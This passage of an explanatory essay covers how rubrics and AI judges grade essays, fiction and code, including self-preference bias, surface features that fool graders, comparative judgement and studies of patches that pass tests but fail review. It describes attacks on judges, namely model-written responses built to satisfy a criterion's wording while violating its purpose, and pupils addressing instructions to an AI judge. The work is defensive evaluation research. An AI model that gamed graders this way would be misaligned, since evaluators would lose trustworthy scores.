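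Self-preference has proved harder to remove. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) began with criteria that a program can verify, such as "contains no commas", so they knew the correct verdicts. They then counted how often judges passed outputs that had failed a criterion. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake when the output was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were correct, the ratio compares small error rates, but the result still shows that clear criteria don't prevent the bias.

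On HealthBench, where the criteria need more judgement, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy. Five of the 12 judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much milder under a rubric than when judges compared two responses directly, and that a majority vote among judges from different companies reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

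A judge may also favour models' work over people's. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares a model's ratings of feedback on students' work with human ratings of the same feedback. The model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than people did and a language model's feedback higher. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that judges preferred model-written sections in tests on computer science papers.

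### Features that stand in for quality

Automated essay scoring had the same problem long before language models. In the 1960s, the American educational psychologist Ellis Page began building a program to score school essays. Teachers care about intrinsic qualities such as fluency and good word choice, which Page called "trins". His program instead measured "proxes", approximations such as the essay's length, its average word length and its number of commas. It weighted the proxes to best predict teachers' grades. Its grades agreed with a teacher's about as well as two teachers' grades agreed with each other.

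The method worked because pupils with a large vocabulary tend to use longer words, and pupils with more to say tend to write more. But a long essay full of long words can still be meaningless. To show this, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program called the Babel Generator in 2014. It took up to three keywords and produced grammatical nonsense full of long words and elaborate sentences. Commercial scoring programs gave some of these essays high marks.

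A current language model would presumably recognise Babel's essays as nonsense, since it responds to far more than word length. But it can still mistake less obvious surface features for quality. Clear headings, defined terms, a caveat beside every claim and a paragraph on the opposing view used to suggest a careful writer because they took effort. A language model can now add them to a bad argument in seconds. A grader trained on older writing may still treat them as evidence of care, particularly if it can't tell whether the argument works.

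Rubrics strengthen this tendency because most criteria require something to be present. A rubric for the high-street essay might have ten items worth one point each, including deliveries, emergency vehicles, disabled drivers, air quality and bus routes. The writer has left these five out to concentrate on whether shops would lose customers. If she adds a sentence on each, and the judge gives credit for 60% of such sentences, her score rises by three points on average. Unless another criterion penalises padding, she loses no points for the additions, even if they make her best argument harder to find.

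An item's absence doesn't show the judge whether the writer forgot it or decided that it didn't belong. Li and colleagues' early rubrics for introductions had the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a list directs the judge's attention to some features and so lets it ignore everything else.

The rubric's author could reduce the pull towards coverage by replacing the five items with "examines at least two practical effects in depth", which lets the writer choose which effects to cover. She could also add a criterion such as "every paragraph helps the argument", but applying it takes judgement, and a grader that favours coverage may pass the padded essay anyway.

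### Polish under a human grader

Grading problems don't always come from the automated grader. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a Korean study in which people did all the grading. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Elementary, middle and high school students wrote six of the essays, and four language models instructed to write at the same three levels wrote the other 24.

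The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Park and Han break the gap down by criterion. These are the five largest leads for the models and the three largest for the students:

| Criterion | Higher average | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and other writing conventions | Models | 4.72 |
| Register that suits the genre | Models | 3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | Models | 2.47 |
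| Sentence construction | Models | 2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | Models | 2.06 |
| Creative content | Students | 3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | Students | 1.18 |
| Creative expression | Students | 0.75 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap between the models' essays and the children's. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. These two criteria can distinguish a model's essay from a child's, but they are almost useless for deciding which of two models writes better.

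The weights helped the models, because half of the points were for expression, whereas the official Korean framework that the readers adapted gives it 10 points out of 45. More polished expression explains much of the models' lead, but not all of it. They also led by about 6 points out of 40 on content and by nearly 4 out of 10 on organisation, and Park and Han found that they stayed ahead under other weightings.

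The study is too small to show how students and models compare in general. It has only two student essays for each school level. The gap between student and model scores shrinks from 24.75 points at elementary school to 8.63 at high school, which suggests that much of it reflects the students' ages. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it.

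The study does show clearly that a total can hide a pattern, since the models led overall but the students led on three criteria. The students' lead on those criteria is uncertain, because the readers barely agreed with one another on them (0.09 to 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.61 for the total). Pombal and colleagues found that criteria on which judges disagree are more prone to self-preference, so removing them can make grading fairer. But if the Korean readers had removed their three most disputed criteria on creativity and phrasing, the models' lead would have grown by 5 points, to about 23.

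### A judge that preferred the worse paragraph

*On Slop*, an essay on the blog Universal Prior, describes how a blogger who drafts posts with Claude tried to get rid of the usual AI style. The test paragraph was about how unlikely it is that one person could succeed in bodybuilding, film and politics, as Arnold Schwarzenegger did. The blogger had a model write five versions from the same notes and asked a model grader to choose the best. The blogger thought the winner, which began "Here's the puzzle" and ended "And yet there he is", was worse than the original paragraph.

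To see whether this was bad luck, the blogger blindly ranked human text against a model's rewrites, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge chose it in only 5%. Choosing at random would have favoured the human text about half the time, so the judge strongly favoured the rewrites, which the blogger usually considered worse. Reversing its choices wouldn't have solved the problem, because the text that such a judge ranks lowest isn't necessarily the best. The blogger suspects that the judge learnt from the style it was supposed to filter out, and therefore rates that style highly.

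The essay distinguishes two things that people call slop, poor thinking and a recognisable AI style, and the eventual solution treats them separately. A program counts phrases and statistical patterns typical of AI prose. Several critics, each a model with a strict rubric, check for one kind of faulty thinking each. Another model rewrites the sentences they flag, and the system rejects any edit that raises the program's count. In a second blind test, on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the results to a frontier model's single rewrite and chose them about as often as the human originals.

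These results depend on the taste of one person, who had built the system and recognised some of the human paragraphs. Even so, they are encouraging for rubrics. The language models failed to pick the best paragraph, but they became useful when each checked for a single fault. They still needed a simple program to control the style, and the blogger admits that the final prose is a bit flat.

### Showy effects in fiction

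In fiction, surface appeal can come from flashy effects that catch the reader's attention at once. *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, analyses stories by R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The model's visible effort to write well was part of the problem, because it crammed the stories with these effects, which Nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg.

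Many of these effects combine something abstract with something physical. In one AI story, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor like amber. The writers Nostalgebraist and Coagulopath catalogued such effects in the work of several models, along with a small set of recurring images such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. A reader who has seen about ten of R1's stories can recognise the next one immediately.

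Each of these images could earn credit under a criterion such as "uses vivid and original imagery". The jar of laughter is vivid, and a judge given only one story has no evidence that it is unoriginal. Grading each work in a fresh prompt prevents order effects, but it also prevents the judge from detecting when 40 stories use the same trick. An author who cares about originality has to look at a batch of outputs together or use a program to count recurring images.

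A striking image can also mean almost nothing in its place, and a reader may need a second look to notice. Sibley's man without taste, who relies on rules, would probably approve of the jar of laughter. A more demanding criterion would require the grader to say what the image adds to the scene. But a model can nearly always produce a plausible answer, so the rubric's author should attach examples of images that looked good at first but that experienced readers rejected.

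### What a good rubric can repair

A rubric can still help a judge. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), one judge chose the better response in Zhang and colleagues' hard pairs 55.2% of the time with no rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it had written itself and 83.1% with the human rubric. GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger model, did little better with its own rubrics, at 60.3%. The paper's own method, which learns criteria by testing whether they separate hard pairs, came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics. The judge could evidently apply good criteria to misleading responses when it was given them.

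In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap AI judges given an exam's rubric produced the same scores as the most expensive ones, and they favoured neither longer answers nor answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric. An essay about a high street has no official answer, so anyone grading one can't expect the same improvement from a rubric.

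Human markers also respond to surface features. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares how closely human and model scores correlate with essay length. On one large set of essays, the correlation was 0.71 for human scores and much lower for the model's. On a second set the two were almost equal (0.37 for humans and 0.39 for the model), and on a third the model's was higher (0.33, against 0.18 for humans).

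A correlation between essay length and human grades doesn't prove bias, because a pupil with more to say may write an essay that is both longer and better. But it does mean that human grades can contain the same shortcuts as an automated judge's, and a rubric tuned to match those grades may preserve the shortcuts. Polished AI writing can also impress teachers. Park and Han cite a large 2023 study in which teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those of non-native students.

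### Whose standard the rubric should serve

So far, "surface" has meant whatever experts are not fooled by. Some studies suggest that ordinary readers judge differently. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed people with little experience of poetry poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT, and the readers rated the imitations higher overall. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a fault.

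A later study complicates the contrast between expert and ordinary readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained writers and language models at imitating the styles of award-winning authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages, and ordinary readers shifted in the same direction. The experts had therefore objected to something in the usual AI style that bothered ordinary readers less, rather than to all machine writing.

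If ordinary readers prefer the smoother text, an automated grader that rewards it may be matching their standard but not the experts'. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the work. A hospital that grades leaflets on how to take a medicine should care most about whether patients understand them, even if doctors find them dull. A literary magazine has good reason to follow its editors, who have read thousands of submissions and know which effects its readers will soon tire of. Whoever writes a rubric should decide whose judgement it ought to reproduce before collecting criteria, and then test whether the grades it produces match the grades those people give.

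Readers in an experiment usually see a short text once, which is when an eyeball kick works best, whereas a subscriber reads the same writer every week. A company that wants to know whether its customers like a model's style should ask them again after they have read it for a month, because by then the repetition that annoyed Nostalgebraist may annoy them too.

Some criteria, such as whether a patient leaflet gives the right dose, shouldn't depend on anyone's preference. Patients may well choose the leaflet that is easier to read, and they usually can't tell that its dose is wrong.

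## Checking the rubric against expert judgement, and grading by comparison

Once a rubric's author has decided whose judgement it should reproduce, she can test whether it does. She can look for works it grades wrongly to learn what to fix, and count how often its grades match the experts' grades to learn how much the faults matter. If agreement stays low, she may get better results by dropping the rubric and asking graders only which of two works is better.

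### Hunting for counterexamples

Sadler suggests looking for two kinds of counterexample to a rubric: outstanding works that don't excel on every criterion, and works that are strong on every criterion but not good. This is a strict test, since ideally nobody should be able to find, write or adapt either kind. He treats the result as a matter of degree, so a few counterexamples count against a rubric without making it useless.

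To find criteria that are too strict, the rubric's author can grade work that experts already admire, such as prize-winning features or code changes that a team still shows to newcomers, and read whatever scores lowest. Suppose a celebrated essay on closing a high street to cars loses points because it has no paragraph on the opposing view. She asks experts whether adding one would improve the essay, and if they say no, the criterion is too strict. She can also test a criterion by having excellent work edited. If an editor can delete the closing summary from five excellent essays without making any of them worse, the rubric shouldn't require a summary.

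The second part starts with experts reading 30 of the essays the rubric scored highest, mixed with others so that they can't tell which are which. Any top scorer they consider poor is a counterexample. Finding none is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 10% of the top scorers were poor, a random sample of 30 would still include none of them about 4% of the time.

Deliberately written samples matter more in this second search, because most writers don't write to satisfy the rubric, but a model trained on its score will. The rubric's author can give a writer the rubric and ask for an essay that satisfies every line but makes a worthless argument. For example, the writer might back each claim about the high street with a correct, specific figure about motorways. If that essay scores 9 out of 10, the rubric's author has to change "a specific fact backs each main claim" to "a specific and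 relevant fact backs each main claim".

To find out what went wrong, the author asks experts to score the counterexample on each criterion. If their scores differ from the judge's, the judge has misapplied a criterion. If they accept all the scores but disagree with the total, as with essays P and Q, the rule for combining scores is wrong. If they point to a quality the rubric doesn't cover, a criterion is missing. She should keep every counterexample and rerun the whole set whenever she changes the rubric, because a fix can bring back an old fault.

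### Using a model to attack the rubric

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) at Amazon automate the second search. One language model writes a response intended to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a judge scores the response from 0 to 10. Another model, which is given neither the attack strategy nor the score, classifies the response as either meeting the criterion or only exploiting its wording. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that score highly and are classified as exploits.

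Their example of a weak rubric requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent customer-service reply that promises 60 days to return a purchase, when the shop's policy is 30 days for electronics.

When a criterion is easy to fool, a model reads the failures and proposes a new wording. The new wording can restrict when the criterion applies, deny credit for a particular trick or cap the score. It can add at most two clauses against gaming, and the whole criterion must stay within 150 words. The researchers accept an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate test cases without making judges disagree much more. These edits cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed.

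More than a third of the attacks therefore still worked. This success rate depends on the verifying model, which may reject answers an expert would accept and miss faults an expert would see. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a rubric than for declaring one safe.

The attack is one of four checks, or axes, in the audit:

| Axis | Question | How Roy and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
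| Structural adequacy | Is each criterion well formed? | Three models vote on five properties, such as whether it covers a single behaviour and has clear limits |
| Reliability | Do the results stay the same? | Agreement between judges, repeated runs of one judge, and reworded criteria |
| Preference fit | Does the rubric help predict which response people prefer? | The judge's accuracy on pairs that people have compared, and how widely the criteria apply |
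| Adversarial robustness | Can bad work score well? | The verified fool rate |

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods on four sets of preference data, and no method did best on every measure. Judges agreed most when using rubrics from AgentEval, which derives criteria from a description of the task (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rubrics from Auto-Rubric, which derives criteria from preferences, were the hardest to fool (30%) and the most accurate (68.7%). Choosing the rubric with the highest agreement between judges would therefore have meant choosing a less accurate one.

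In the audit, the researchers also found criteria that separate responses without showing which is better. For example, many pairs differ in length, but the longer response may be preferred in only about half of them. The researchers dropped criteria on which the preferred responses didn't score higher often enough, and the judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. Accuracy means agreement with whoever supplied the preferences, so a rubric author who wants to match experts needs preferences from experts.

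### Finding faults before grading anything

Some faults are visible in the rubric itself. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine: subjective language, conditions the judge cannot verify, badly set weights, and criteria that are missing, misaligned, rigid, redundant, easy to exploit, or made up of several requirements.

To check the weights, they borrow a measure that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. Each of N experts says whether a criterion is essential. If n of them say yes, its content validity ratio is

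CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

With five experts, four yes votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two give −0.2. A rubric should generally put more weight on criteria with higher ratios.

Aich and colleagues calculated the ratios for 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, where AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands. In 12 rubrics, every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare with the weights. In 10 of the other 48, the weights gave more credit to criteria that the panel considered less essential. In the average rubric, a response could fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight and still keep 95% of the points.

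However, GPT-5.5 cast all of the panel's votes. For each task, it invented five expert personas, such as an interventional cardiologist for a task on emergency heart care, and voted as each of them. The result shows that a language model and the human authors disagreed about what matters, but not who was right. The vote would be worth repeating with real experts, who could vote on a 20-item rubric in a few minutes.

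The researchers also deliberately made 720 faulty versions of the rubrics and tested whether a simple classifier and Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the type of damage. The classifier, which used 17 measurements of each rubric, was right 75.0% of the time. Opus, which read the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because its measurements compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which an author with a faulty rubric wouldn't have. Opus recognised an undamaged rubric only 18% of the time, so an author who asks a model what is wrong with her rubric is likely to be told of a fault even if there isn't one.

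Optimising a rubric for these measurements would also be a mistake. When the researchers merged several criteria into one, the rubric's average relevance score rose because a broad criterion covers more of the task, but a broad criterion is also harder to apply.

### Asking experts to compare works blind

To find out how often a rubric goes wrong, its author needs experts' verdicts on a sample of the work it will grade. A simple method is to show them pairs of texts and ask which is better overall. The experts shouldn't know who or what wrote the texts or how the rubric scored them, and they shouldn't have read the rubric recently. The author varies which text comes first, has at least two experts judge each pair, and counts how often the rubric gives the higher score to the text an expert chose.

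The natural benchmark for a rubric is how often experts agree with each other. Suppose the rubric prefers the same item in a pair as an expert does 73% of the time. If two experts agree on 75% of pairs, the rubric is almost as good a guide to one expert's choice as a colleague would be, but if they agree on 95%, it is a poor guide.

A rubric can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose one text in every pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 85% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² of the pairs, or 74.5%, while a perfect rubric would agree with each of them on 85%. So a rubric that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other may still have room to improve, and the majority verdict of several experts is a better target than any single expert's verdict.

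The author should also allow for luck. Cohen's kappa, which Shaib and colleagues used for their copy-editors, does this by rescaling agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When graders must choose between two texts and pick the first as often as the second, chance agreement is 50%, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. Chance agreement can be much higher for pass-or-fail verdicts. If two graders each pass 90% of essays at random, they will agree 82% of the time. If graders with those same pass rates actually agreed 85% of the time, kappa would be only 0.17.

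*PReMISE* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle more than two graders and missing grades, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

### When the average hides a failure

Even a corrected figure can mislead if it mixes different kinds of work. In this invented example, experts and a rubric each choose the better text in 100 pairs:

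| Pairs | Number | Rubric matches experts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts by people | 60 | 52 | 87% | 0.73 |
| One text by a model | 40 | 18 | 45% | −0.10 |
| All pairs | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.40 |

The rubric matches expert judgement very well on pairs of human texts, but no better than chance when one of the texts comes from a model. The overall agreement rate of 70% obscures this difference, and looks respectable if the experts agree with one another on 75% of the pairs. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 93% for the human pairs and 30% to 60% for the mixed pairs.

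The overall figure depends mostly on the mix of pairs the author collected. The same rubric would score about 82% on a set of 90 human pairs and 10 mixed ones, but 49% if the proportions were reversed.

The author should next read the 22 mixed pairs that the rubric got wrong. If it favoured the model's text in 20 of them, it is probably rewarding something that models supply and experts don't value, such as full coverage. If the errors favour both models and experts, the criteria may be too vague. Neither group in the table covers pairs in which models wrote both texts, so she should test those too, especially if she plans to use the rubric to choose between models.

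It is best to choose the groups before looking at the results. With 100 pairs split into 20 groups of five, some groups will look terrible by luck.

### From a list to a scale

This test treats the experts' choices as correct, and the experts make them without a list. An author could therefore collect such choices and grade with them directly. In this method, called comparative judgement, graders repeatedly say which of two works is better, and a formula turns their answers into a scale. A grader can prefer essay Q to essay P without naming the quality that makes it better or deciding how much spelling should count, so the method can draw on knowledge that she couldn't put into a rubric.

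No More Marking, a company that runs assessments for schools, has used comparative judgement on nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* traces the theory to the American psychometrician Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and argues that people are better at comparing things than at placing them on an absolute scale. In the company's online game, most players identify fewer than half of eight shades of purple correctly, but get all the comparisons right. One reader objected in the comments that he had never learnt to associate a number with a shade of purple, but had spent many years learning to judge writing. This objection seems fair, and research by Ofqual, the English exams regulator, is better evidence. According to the company, Ofqual found that comparative judgement was as accurate as having two people mark each script, and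 took half the time.

A common way to build the scale is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each work a strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters. If works A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that a grader prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If two pieces have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. The stronger piece's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The computer finds the strengths that make the graders' choices most likely. For example, if A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 73 of 100, A comes out about 2 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Graders can therefore skip many of the comparisons in a large batch, where 30 essays form 435 possible pairs.

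Only differences between strengths count, so adding 5 to every strength changes nothing. The best essay in a weak batch will be at the top of that batch's scale even if it deserves a low grade. To fix this, the author can include a few essays with known grades in every batch. No More Marking links its assessments so that schools can compare scores from different years.

The formula also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If graders usually prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, no three scores can match those preferences. A single score can also hide disagreement between experts, since an essay that half the editors love and half dislike may get the same score as one that everybody finds adequate.

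### Learning to predict the choice

The same formula can train a model to grade stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, collected 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. Their model gives each story a score r, and training tries to reduce

loss = −log(P), where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

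r₁ being the score of the preferred story and r₂ that of the other. If the preferred story is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more.

Upvotes depend on many things besides quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winner to be the newer story, since older stories have had longer to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A model trained without this last step preferred the longer story in most cases.

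The best trained model chose the more popular story in 78% of new pairs. The best of ten general-purpose judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%, though all ten are now old. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons used in training, so they may have been poor. But the drop would also make sense if part of the readers' standard is tacit, because a model that has to give reasons before choosing may rely on whatever is easy to put into words.

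The trained model had the same weakness as the rubric in the invented example. All its training stories came from a human forum. Fein and colleagues tested it on five sets that Chakrabarty and colleagues had assembled, largely from AI-written text. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story the model ranked highest for each prompt with the one it ranked lowest. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues present this as support for their model, but the margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

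The 78% also measures agreement with Reddit users, who seem to like twists and clever punchlines, and a literary editor might choose differently.

### Language models as comparing judges

No More Marking first tried giving language models a rubric and asking them to mark each piece of writing. The company found the results underwhelming because the models sometimes made large, inexplicable errors. *Can you find the AI howler?* describes its replacement method. A model makes thousands of comparisons, the formula turns them into a scale, and teachers check the scale with their own comparisons.

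No More Marking reports that AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, and its website now advertises 82% to 83%. The company reports that people agree with one another about 85% of the time. Measured by agreement with experts, the AI judges are nearly as good as another teacher.

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* goes further, claiming that across nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, every really big disagreement between AI and human judges was due to human error. Most of these errors apparently came from teachers' reactions to handwriting, which can't affect a model reading typed text. But the company sells the service and doesn't claim that outsiders decided who was right. The claim would be more convincing if outside teachers had read typed copies of the disputed pairs without knowing which piece the AI had chosen and which the human judges had.

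These figures also come from pupils' writing in schools, so they don't show how well the AI judges would handle an essay that a pupil had polished with a chatbot. The rubric in the invented example would have looked excellent on a sample of pupils' own writing.

The company recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and people 10%, which is enough for people to see each piece twice. When a reader asked about pupils who might address instructions to the AI judge or learn phrases that raise their AI scores, No More Marking replied that these human readings would catch such problems. A teacher would notice a sentence demanding full marks, but is less likely to notice a phrase that only raises the AI score, because it may look like ordinary good writing.

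### Giving the judge one graded example

An author who needs a score for each criterion can still use comparison by giving the judge a graded example. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, shows the judge one expert-graded answer to each task before the judge grades another. The researchers used this method on 245 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education.

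GPT-5 first answered every task. Experts graded its answers without knowing their source, marking each criterion as met or not met and explaining why, and more senior experts checked the grades. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then received the task, the rubric and the graded answer, and used them to grade other models' answers. The graded answer showed the judge how strictly to apply the rubric, but the final score was still a weighted average over a checklist, usually of 15 to 40 items.

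The judge that was given an example agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties. According to *Xpertbench*, judges without the example did significantly worse. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples for chemistry answers, the gain was under three points. A rubric author should therefore measure the benefit on her own task before paying experts to grade an answer to each question.

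The benchmark's organisers kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded any that relied on subjective preference, so their results don't show whether one example can convey a largely tacit standard. For an essay or a story, the author could add one of her collected counterexamples as a second example, a piece that seems to meet every criterion but that experts consider bad, with their explanation of what is wrong.

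### What comparison costs

A writer can't tell from a place on a scale what to improve, and a developer can't tell whether a model's stories are losing because of their plots or their prose. Even the people who run comparisons may not know what an AI judge is responding to. Christodoulou and Wheadon address this question for No More Marking in *The black box of AI assessment*. Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) try to make comparative judgement itself more transparent with a different statistical approach in *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement*.

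Another option is to look for criteria after the judging. No More Marking's *solving marking at scale* describes a project in which the AI will first compare pupils' work and then list typical features of the best and weakest writing. Such a list could help teachers, but a feature can be typical of the best writing without being the reason it was judged best. A rubric author could treat each feature as a possible criterion and apply Sadler's two tests to it.

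Comparison also takes more judgements. If people make 10% of the comparisons and see each essay twice, each essay must appear 20 times in the full set. For a class of 30, that makes 300 comparisons, whereas a rubric needs 30 gradings, but each comparison is quick. No More Marking assumes that a teacher who needs two hours to mark 30 essays with a rubric will need one hour with comparisons alone and six minutes if AI does 90% of them. Six minutes looks optimistic, because 30 comparisons at the company's own pace of 27 to 34 seconds each would take about 14 to 17 minutes, but that is still far less than two hours. Developers can grade a single output with a rubric as soon as a model produces it, but to use comparison they also need something to compare it with.

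More comparisons don't correct a judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge overrates every model-written essay by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale. A human essay that is half a point better than a model's will then look half a point worse and lose 62% of their comparisons. Making 30,000 comparisons instead of 300 only gives a more precise estimate of this biased result. Dropping the rubric can even make the bias worse, since the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured was stronger in direct comparisons than in rubric grading.

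A preference for style could also distort the grading of human work. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading AI systems, grading more than 750 student essays, matched the human degree class only about half the time, often misjudged the best and worst essays, and rewarded style over substance. The systems assigned grades rather than comparing pairs, but a judge that favours style when grading would presumably favour it when comparing too.

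An author who uses an AI judge should therefore have her experts compare the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong, such as a polished but empty essay against a rough one with a good argument, or a model's text against a person's. She will learn more from these than from comparisons spread evenly over the batch.

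## Grading code: tests, written criteria and the reviewer's judgement

A grader can run code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with an essay. A unit test is a short program that runs one part of a larger program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For an online shop, a test might click "pay" twice and check that the customer is charged only once. The test should give the same result every time, and neat formatting can't change that result.

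But running the code doesn't show whether the next programmer will understand it. On shared projects, a programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which contains the edits (a patch) and a description of what they do. The people responsible for the code, called maintainers, review the request and merge it into the main version if they accept it. They want the change to be readable, fit the existing codebase, touch only what it needs to, and be maintainable, meaning easy to fix, adapt or extend later. Tests reveal little about these properties, and reviewers often can't fully describe them.

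### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent never saw the tests those programmers had written, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

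Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting errors or similar faults, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing one of these four would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the average time for a whole task.

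Four pull requests are too few to support a percentage, and METR's staff may not share the maintainers' standards. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than most code has to meet.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers as reviewers. It took its coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Each problem comes with tests based on a human programmer's solution. Some tests fail before the code is changed and must pass afterwards, while others already pass and must continue to.

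Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models. Most of the patches had passed these tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch and asked them to ignore missing tests, but otherwise they accepted patches or requested changes as they normally would. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

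METR used this 68% to adjust for inconsistent reviewing. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their pass rates before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The gap between the two rates ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another, so a developer can't estimate acceptance by subtracting a fixed amount from the pass rate.

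The 68% acceptance rate for the human patches is surprisingly low, since a maintainer had once accepted all of them. The reviewers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned finishing touches. A rubric that matched one maintainer perfectly could therefore still disagree with another fairly often. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

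The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models. Still, the study shows that a pass rate measures only part of what maintainers require.

### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, including tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found evidence that models had been trained on benchmark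 material, and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for its most capable models.

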